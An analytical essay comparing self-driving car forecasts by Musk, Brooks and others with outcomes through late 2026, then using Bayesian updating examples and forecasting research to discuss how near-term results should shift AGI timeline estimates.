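Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast autonomous Teslas since 2013. Most of his forecasts are about Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that Tesla sells to car owners, who still have to watch the road while it drives.

| Date | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Autonomy for "90 percent of miles driven" | 2016 | Missed |
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
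| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019 | Door-to-door trips "without an intervention, this year" | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Missed |
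| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Opened on time, but with a Tesla employee in each car |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | End of 2026 | About 2,000 registered in Texas by 4 December |
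| July 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | "dozens of major cities by the end of the year" | End of 2026 | Eight by early December |
| December 2026 | "I would be shocked if unsupervised FSD doesn't work everywhere on Earth next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk has usually predicted full autonomy within three years, and his longest-range forecast was one of his better ones. In October 2014 he expected that by 2023 people would be able to get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at their destination. Tesla first carried paying passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car in January 2026, and only in Austin. By then he had given several earlier dates for full autonomy.

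He was just as confident about the forecasts that failed. He said his February 2019 forecast was "not a question mark". He has been more accurate about specific events a few weeks or months away. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would first drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on 28 June, and one did a day early. In January 2026 he said production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly.

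Musk's latest forecast, that unsupervised Tesla FSD will be available worldwide in 2027, may be hard to grade. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he said he was 99% confident and that government approvals would be the only constraint, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). If the software isn't on the road in most countries at the end of 2027, Tesla could say that it works and that regulators are holding it back. Musk made a similar argument in June 2016, when he called autonomous driving basically a solved problem and said regulators would need at least another year.

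Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has been more cautious than Musk. He said in October 2026 that the main obstacles to expanding the taxi service were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, as ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports. In April, Musk had said that customers' own cars would probably drive unsupervised by the end of the year. Elluswamy moved this to about the second quarter of 2027 and, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*, limited it to cars driving as part of Tesla's taxi fleet, in districts the fleet already serves.

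### The sceptics

Some experts expected the technology to take decades. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation wouldn't arrive until 2075, and no such car exists yet.

Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that in 2018 people were drawing conclusions from the hype, such as that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. He responded with a list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

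| Brooks's prediction, January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | About right |
| Such services in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025, with its own fleet | Right |
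| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 in autumn 2026 | Open, probably right |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Wrong by eight years |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't mark his prediction as simply wrong, because Waymo's cars need help from remote staff when they get stuck and are less flexible than a human driver about where they stop. But the same definition of "driverless" has to apply to everyone. If it means that a member of the public can pay for a ride with nobody else in the car, Brooks was wrong by eight years, and Musk's June 2025 launch in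 Austin doesn't count as driverless. If it means that no human ever helps, Brooks wasn't wrong, but Waymo hasn't built a driverless taxi.

An earliest date is also easier to get right than a deadline. "No earlier than 2028" would be correct whether 50 cities first had driverless taxis in 2029, in 2060 or never. So Brooks's good score shows that he was right to reject the executives' dates, but it is much weaker evidence that he knew when the technology would arrive.

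His newer judgements about Tesla already look wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on track to become a real service and was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. Eight months later, Tesla began selling rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

Whether the sceptics seem right also depends on when someone asks. Robotaxis in San Francisco had blocked traffic, obstructed emergency crews and injured a few people, and the authorities had ordered them off the streets. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that the sceptics may have felt vindicated, and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon. Four months later, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week.

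### Why the demonstrations came so early

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin on public roads in one of Google's self-driving cars. Waymo didn't open a service there until 2025. The car could already handle an ordinary trip in 2015, so most of the work over the next decade went into handling unusual trips and expanding from one car to a business.

Rare situations are the main reason self-driving cars have taken longer than predicted. A driver meets a few kinds of event every day and thousands of others perhaps once in a lifetime. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a long load stuck out over the truck's rear lift. He had to stand in front of the car to protect the delivery driver. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark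 signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Driverless cars still encounter new situations that they handle badly, even after hundreds of millions of miles. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Waymo had resumed freeway trips only in late July, after an earlier pause of more than two months.

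These cases matter so much because self-driving cars need to be very reliable per mile. A car that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles has a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without one. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, and at that rate they would have made about 360 serious mistakes a day.

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A self-driving car that makes one mistake every 1,000 miles can give an impressive demonstration, but developers would have to halve its error rate about nine times to make it as safe as a human driver. If each halving took a year, that would take about nine years, even with steady progress.

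Proving that a car is this safe takes even longer. A car that crashes as often as people do has about a 5% chance of covering 1.5 million miles without a crash, so a company needs at least that many miles without one to be fairly confident that its car crashes less often. Deaths occur about once per 80 million miles of American driving, so the same test for deaths takes about 240 million miles. Waymo had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, about five and a half years after it opened to the public. A large change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

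Waymo makes the problem smaller by limiting its service to areas it has mapped. Before it opens in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). In some places this now takes only a few months (世界新聞網, *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*). Musk had presented Tesla's system as one that would work anywhere, but by July 2026 Tesla's executives were also explaining their slow expansion in terms of individual cities (BNN Bloomberg, *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, 2026).

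*Remote assistance* lets a company start service before its cars can handle every situation, but it costs money. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or once every 206 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so Waymo needs more help as its fleet drives more. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and Musk says the software that would let owners do this isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

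*Regulation* adds delay, because cities, states and national governments each have their own rules. American rules generally require a brake pedal, though a manufacturer can apply to put up to 2,500 cars without one on the road (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of applying, and the federal safety agency is examining whether it was entitled to. Dutch officials tested Tesla's driver-assistance system for more than 18 months before approving it in April 2026, and the driver still has to supervise it. But regulation can't explain most of the missed dates, because Tesla's cars weren't ready to drive alone when those dates passed.

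The last cause is the cost per vehicle. Waymo fits its cars with laser sensors, which cost more than the cameras Tesla relies on. It also has to buy, clean, charge and store every car. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its miles in California carried no passenger. In January 2026 Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year, and the next month Waymo raised $16 billion from investors. A company without a parent as rich as Alphabet would probably have had to stop long ago, as several did.

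### How large the services are now

Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, and by autumn it had grown from a few markets to 15, as UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports. Its weekly rides therefore doubled every six or seven months. At the start of 2026 Waymo promised to expand from five cities to ten that year, so it is one company that beat its own forecast.

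Growth has been slower since the spring. In October Waymo was still reporting "more than 500,000" rides a week. Hubbard's more exact figures for California show 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous peak in April. In February Waymo's co-chief executive forecast that paid rides would pass a million by the end of the year. She must have meant a million a week, since the company was already giving 400,000. At its recent pace, Waymo will miss that target.

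Waymo's service area is still growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that the company planned to complete within a week in October. Waymo also reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting even the lightest contact, its lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. Its cars had driven 2 million miles without a supervisor on board by the end of September 2026 and more than 10 million by 3 December, according to an investor's summary in Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026). This lifetime total is less than a third of what Waymo drove in California in one quarter. Tesla's service covers parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, from 24 square miles around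 Tampa to 690 around Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car.

Tesla had registered 1,958 vehicles for driverless use in Texas by 4 December, and in November it overtook Waymo there. The register counts cars with permission to operate, which may be far more than the number carrying passengers. Even if all of them were in service, they would be about 0.2% of the million robotaxis Musk promised for 2020. *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026) summarises Tesla's safety report, which lists no injuries from the service between 22 January and 18 October. The cars drove a few million miles in that time, far too few to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

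### Who was right depends on the milestone

The sceptics have been right so far about level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere. Brooks notes that no company claims to have reached level 5, and every deadline for it so far has been missed.

The more careful optimists were better at predicting when a driverless taxi service would operate in one large city. Brin was off by three years, while Brooks's prediction about San Francisco was off by eight. Musk was wrong about when Tesla would offer such a service, though another company was running one within four years of his April 2019 forecast.

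Driverless cars still account for a very small share of trips. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there in one quarter, almost half of them without passengers, which was about 0.04% of the driving in the state, its biggest market. Someone who predicted in 2016 that most people would stop owning cars by the mid-2020s was wrong, even though the technology now works in many cities.

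Different planners needed forecasts of different milestones. A city taxi regulator had to be ready for the first service, and one that had relied on Brooks's 2032 date would have been unprepared. A transport ministry deciding whether to build roads and train bus drivers needed to know what share of trips self-driving cars would make. If it had believed the carmakers in 2016 and cut back, it would now have too few roads and bus drivers.

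The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. Brooks recalls that the phrase originally included a family car that would take its owners wherever they asked. Most people now use it for a taxi service in a limited area. Judging an old prediction by the new meaning makes it look more accurate than it was.

### How office and research work compare with driving

AI that does office and research work also needs to be reliable. If an AI agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A customer who sees a recording of one success learns little about how often the agent fails. Rare cases matter too, because an agent that handles ordinary invoices perfectly may pay a fraudulent one that a clerk would have questioned.

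Human supervision lets people use a system long before it is reliable enough to work alone. Tesla has about 1.74 million paying customers for software that a driver must watch, while a few thousand cars are allowed to drive without one. Office AI could spread in the same order, with many people checking its drafts well before firms let it act unsupervised. San Francisco's power cut suggests a weakness in this arrangement, because every car ran the same software and needed help for the same reason at the same time. A firm with one employee overseeing 50 copies of an AI agent could face the same problem when something unusual happens to all of them.

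Slow adoption probably applies to AI as well. Waymo took about five and a half years after its public launch to reach 500,000 rides a week, and it still has only a very small share of the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly slow to adopt AI.

Physical danger may be less of an obstacle for transformative AI than it was for self-driving cars. A car in traffic has to act within a second and can't undo a collision, while a programmer can test an AI's code before using it and throw away nine bad attempts out of ten. People are also extremely reliable drivers, so a self-driving car has to meet a very high standard. Researchers often fail, and an AI whose experiments mostly fail could still be useful if it ran enough of them. These differences are smaller for work where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as prescribing drugs, moving money or running a power grid.

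Self-driving taxi services also differ from AI models in needing a fleet of vehicles. For every taxi it adds, Waymo must build a car and find somewhere to park it. A company that has trained an AI model can run another copy as soon as it has a free chip, and can offer the model in every country on the same day. The supply of chips and electricity still limits how many copies the company can run, but one data centre can serve customers on several continents.

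A company doesn't need permission from each city before its AI writes software or analyses data there. Doctors and lawyers need licences, so AI may spread through medicine and law more in the way self-driving taxis have spread. Research inside an AI company is the least restricted of these uses, because the company can decide for itself how many errors to tolerate.

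## How far should a near-term hit or miss move a long-term forecast?

A near-term result should move a long-term forecast a lot only if the result was much more likely if transformative AI is close than if it is far off. Missed robotaxi deadlines were likely either way, so they should move the forecast only a little. An AI that can do a day of a programmer's work is stronger evidence, at least for someone who hadn't already expected it.

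When a prediction comes due, a planner can learn about the forecaster, the forecaster's account of why the event would happen, and the date when transformative AI will arrive. A result can matter for one of these and hardly affect the others. The AI agents that Altman promised for 2025 arrived about a year late, and only in programming, so a planner should add some delay to his next short-term promise. But the delay is weak evidence against his account of progress, because agents did become useful through more computing power and training. It is even weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2032 or 2050.

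People often mistake a changed date for a reason to distrust the forecaster. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the team behind *AI 2027* had pushed its forecast back by years. The team's reply, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), points out that the newspapers had compared the year the team once thought most likely with a newer median. A commenter on the project's blog also saw a delay, from 2027 to 2031, and lost some trust in the team. But when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so much of that delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median.

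Forecast dates can also move without any news about AI. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the team had corrected mistakes in its model. A planner who had relied on that model had good reason to make the same change.

### Two updates from the same starting point

Suppose a ministry thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 60% chance of arriving later or never. A company then misses its date for launching robotaxis. The ministry thinks the chance of this miss was 70% if AGI is coming by 2035 and 90% if it isn't. Both numbers are high because such dates usually slip, and robotaxis would still face cautious regulators and strange traffic situations even if AGI were coming by 2035.

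The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78. Multiplying the ministry's starting odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 by this ratio gives odds of 0.52, so the missed date lowers the ministry's estimate by six points, from 40% to about 34%.

Suppose the ministry, again starting from 40%, learns that AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a whole day. It gives this success a probability of 0.7 if AGI is coming early and 0.2 if it isn't. The ratio of 3.5 raises the odds from 0.67 to 2.33, which brings the estimate to 70%.

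| Result | Probability if AGI is early | Probability if AGI is late | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi date missed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Robotaxi date met | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% |
| AI succeeds at day-long software tasks | 0.7 | 0.2 | 70% |
| AI fails at day-long software tasks | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20% |

The size of each update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in its row of the table. A result that was equally likely either way should leave the estimate at 40%, however spectacular it is. Missed deadlines are such weak evidence partly because nearly everyone should have expected them. On these invented numbers, a robotaxi service that opened on time would have been much stronger evidence than one that missed its deadline.

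People who disagree about AGI will often disagree about these probabilities too. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts about what tests measure might think that AI had a 50% chance of mastering day-long software tasks even if AGI is decades away. The ratio then falls to 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and the same success raises the estimate only to 48%. The two forecasters disagree about whether skill at well-specified programming carries over to the rest of human work, and more success at programming won't settle that.

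Epoch AI's review provides a real example of a ratio close to one. Volunteers who expected human-level AI early forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it late, so someone undecided between the two views in January should have been roughly as undecided in December.

A planner should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the ministry already assumed that AI would keep improving at software when it estimated 40%, that improvement can't move the estimate much. If it had been 95% sure that AI would pass the day-long test, a pass could raise the estimate only to 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 42%, even if success were certain in a world with early AGI.

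Wiblin applied this rule to his own forecast in July 2026. He had expected task length to keep doubling every four months, so he didn't change his forecast when it did. Surprises such as the explosive growth in AI revenue and the arrival of useful agents about a year sooner than he might have guessed led him to expect AGI earlier, while AI's continued trouble with messy work led him to expect it later. On balance, he moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier.

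One of Wiblin's surprises concerned his model of progress. In January he had argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting AI use more computing power on each question, which would eventually make AI more expensive than a human worker. He withdrew most of that argument after Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful AI run on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks grew longer.

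### What waiting teaches

A year in which AGI doesn't arrive is also evidence, though usually weak. Suppose a planner gives two hypotheses a 50% probability each. On the fast one, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, and on the slow one it has a 2% chance.

Three years then pass without AGI. The probability of this was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 under the fast hypothesis and 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.94 under the slow one. The planner's weight on the fast hypothesis is now 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.94), or about 35%. The chance of AGI in the following year, averaged over both hypotheses, has fallen from 11% to about 8%. After ten years without AGI, the weight on the fast hypothesis would be 12% and the chance for the next year about 4%.

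Because of this, an honest forecaster's date can keep moving later. Someone certain of the 20% yearly chance would say every January that AGI was probably about three years away. If three years passed without AGI, they would have done nothing wrong, since that outcome had a 51% chance. After ten years without it, they should seriously doubt the 20%, and if they still predict the same short delay with the same confidence, they are ignoring evidence.

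A constant yearly chance of AGI is a simplification. Most real forecasts put little probability on the next few months and more on the years after. If a forecaster thinks AGI can't arrive before companies finish a new generation of data centres in 2029, an uneventful 2027 shouldn't change their forecast.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how much waiting alone can move a median. He put a 28% probability on AGI arriving before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029 and 35% on it arriving in the next term, with a median at the end of 2030. If the current term ended without AGI and he had learned nothing else, only the remaining 72% of his original distribution would still be possible. Half of that is 36%, so his new median would fall just after the next term ends, in early 2033, about two years later than before.

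Planners who see three years pass without AGI will also see whether AI took over more and more research in that time or stalled. That evidence about progress will usually matter more than the passage of time.

### How much should a forecast swing?

A rational forecaster's current belief equals the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by probability. Before the robotaxi date, the ministry thinks there is an 82% chance that the company will miss it (0.40 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.9). A miss would lower the ministry's estimate from 40% to 34%, and a success would raise it to 67%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 40%. If they averaged 45%, the ministry would already have a reason to raise its estimate to 45%.

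The ministry can be 82% sure that it will soon lower its estimate, but it can't expect to lower it on average, because the unlikely success would raise the estimate by much more than the miss would lower it. FutureSearch therefore slightly overstates the principle when it writes that good Bayesians can't predict the direction of their next update. But it usefully advises that someone who feels they will soon move their dates earlier should ask why they haven't done so yet.

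The same principle leads to a test of whether people change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare two quantities for a yes-or-no question. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability. *Uncertainty* is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it is highest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

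In the software test example, the ministry starts at 40%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It thinks AI has a 40% chance of passing the test.

| Outcome | Chance | New estimate | Movement | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 40% | 70% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| AI fails | 60% | 20% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Average | | 40% | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Uncertainty falls on average from 0.24 to 0.18, and this reduction of 0.06 equals the average movement. Someone who repeatedly makes large revisions without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, while someone who repeatedly becomes very sure with hardly any movement is probably making a different mistake, such as giving too little weight to new evidence.

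Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so excessive swings seem to be a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market nearly passed the test after the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

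There are some psychological explanations for the excess. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so that their views follow the latest news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If forecasters do the same with AI, they will make too much of each new model release and too little of a two-year trend.

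### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their changing forecasts in unusual detail, so theirs are the obvious ones to check for excessive swings. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the two said only that their medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

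| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

They moved their dates later in 2025 in large part because of arguments and models. Kokotajlo had already moved from 2027 to 2028 that February, mainly because Lifland and a colleague persuaded him to allow for the gap between passing tests and doing real work. In August he moved again after a conversation with another forecaster. Lifland cited the corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and later cited the first results from a replacement model. By November Kokotajlo also thought events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*.

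On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This time they relied more on observation. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Programmers were also paying for AI agents on a large scale, with Anthropic's coding agent earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

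Kokotajlo also changed his forecast because a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. He lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, so this judgement could account for roughly a third of the change, though that estimate is rough because his full forecasting model lets the doublings speed up. This part of the revision is the most open to the charge of overreacting to recent news, since nobody has measured what task length full automation requires.

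The forecasters barely changed their dates in the summer, but became somewhat more confident in them. They had been unhappy with task length as a guide, partly for the reason just given, and added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. His three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak reason because he chose the inputs for all three.

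Then in November, after METR's findings about Anthropic, the team moved its forecast dates much earlier. Under its summer model, such a large speed-up was very unlikely, so a big revision was reasonable if METR's estimate was right.

We can't tell from the medians alone whether these swings were excessive. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values could be rational, because we can't judge whether a movement is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Their proof concerns averages, but medians have the same problem. A two-year revision may be large for someone who was sure of 2028 but small for someone whose 80% interval ran past 2050. The test requires the probability the forecaster gave, at each forecast date, to one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030.

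Suppose that Kokotajlo's probability for that event was 70% in early 2025, 50% in January 2026, 62% in April and 75% in November. Only the 50% comes from his published medians, and the rest are guesses. His total movement would be 0.04 + 0.014 + 0.017, or about 0.07, while his uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.02. That much movement is unremarkable, because someone who starts at 70% should expect a total of 0.21 before the question resolves. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can prove only that a movement of about 2.07 is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, though they suspect the true threshold is closer to 1.31. Even the lower figure would take 33 swings of 20 points each, so three or four reversals of that size are not enough to show that a forecaster is updating irrationally.

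Lifland's earlier forecasts may be more informative than the reversals. Between 2021 and April 2025 his median moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. In 2021 he had assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates, and in 2022 he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two major tests. The five moves could mean that he underreacted each time. But a rational forecaster's median would also keep moving earlier if AGI really is close, because good evidence would keep pointing that way.

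In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, a team member wrote that uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive should fall on average over the next year, but could easily rise. If progress looks slow, the remaining probability spreads over a longer period, when computing power will probably also be growing more slowly. After a year of slow progress, a planner may therefore have a later median and a wider range of dates to prepare for.

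### Does short-range skill last?

A good forecast about next year would be more useful if the people who make such forecasts could also forecast well 20 years ahead. There is little evidence on whether they can. Luke Muehlhauser's review of old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that we can learn very little from them. Many are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and usually nobody had recorded what a simple rule would have predicted, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

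Even precise forecasts can be hard to grade. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts and found its results difficult to use. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study counted the forecast as a failure because it treated it as a prediction of *when* employment would first reach 55.2%, and employment had reached 55% five years early.

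Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, has better data. In his early work, political experts were less accurate on questions three to five years ahead than on those one or two years ahead, but Open Philanthropy notes that the drop was smaller than many people assume. By Tetlock's measure, the experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and 13% in longer-term ones. In his later tournaments, superforecasters were about as good at picking the likelier outcome 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at the longer range. These forecasts covered at most five years, far short of 2050.

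The longest test covers 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Experts on nuclear proliferation clearly beat well-educated people from other fields, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057 on a scale from zero (perfect) to one (worst possible). When the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Experts on borders had no such advantage, with an error of 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew for everyone the further ahead people forecast, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

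So forecasters can have long-range skill, at least in one subject where the causes change slowly. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know which countries have the reactors and the motive. The equivalent for AGI is harder to identify. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance of doing well.

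One question from Tetlock and colleagues is closer to AGI because it concerns an event without a useful record of past cases. In 1997, they asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave 11% over 25 years and the others gave 18%. No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts scored better. But over 100 years the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts, 40% and 42%, so a planner would have gained almost nothing by following the more accurate group on the long-range question. Tetlock and colleagues add that if a nuclear war had broken out, the same experts would have scored worse than everyone else. A record from years without a dramatic event can't show who would have predicted one. This fits the 2022 tournament, where short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

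### Errors in keeping score

People who use past predictions to argue about AI often count only the hits or only the misses. Open Philanthropy notes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing failures. If the ministry counted only five missed robotaxi dates, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.78, its estimate would fall from 40% to 16%. Adding the one success at day-long software tasks would bring it back to 40%. The five misses also shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence. Most robotaxi companies struggled with the same rare situations on the road, so after the first miss the others were even less surprising.

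Changing the milestone afterwards is harder to notice, because there is often a decent reason for it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't openly declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so a forecaster could argue for either date. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts both ways, and the result barely changed. Someone judging AI forecasts can do the same with a disputed word like "driverless".

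The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestones, and has mostly disclosed the changes. It replaced its "superhuman coder" with the slightly less demanding automated coder. Since the summer of 2026, its dates have assumed the fastest technically feasible pace, which some of its earlier forecasts may not have done. Each change makes the dates look a little earlier without any new evidence about AI. When the forecasters scored *AI 2027*, public concern became their largest error, and they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure of it. Leaving public concern out of a calculation about dates is sensible, because it has little to do with how fast AI improves. But anyone who drops a measure only after it fails should publish the scores both with and without it.

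Tetlock and his co-authors propose that opposing schools agree in advance on what each would expect to see and how much a given result would change their minds. Without such an agreement, sceptics can dismiss a successful forecast as luck, and optimists can blame a failure on a badly designed study. A ministry can do this by itself by writing down the 0.7 and the 0.2 before AI attempts the software tasks. It then can't explain away either a success or a failure by deciding afterwards that software was a poor test.

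A planner also has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases to learn from. This choice can matter more than any later update. Of the 21 candidates in Tetlock's 1988 list, three declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the list had included all of the world's roughly 200 countries, even Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have been about 1.5%. Both rates are correct, but an analyst worried about Pakistan needed the one based on the 21 candidates.

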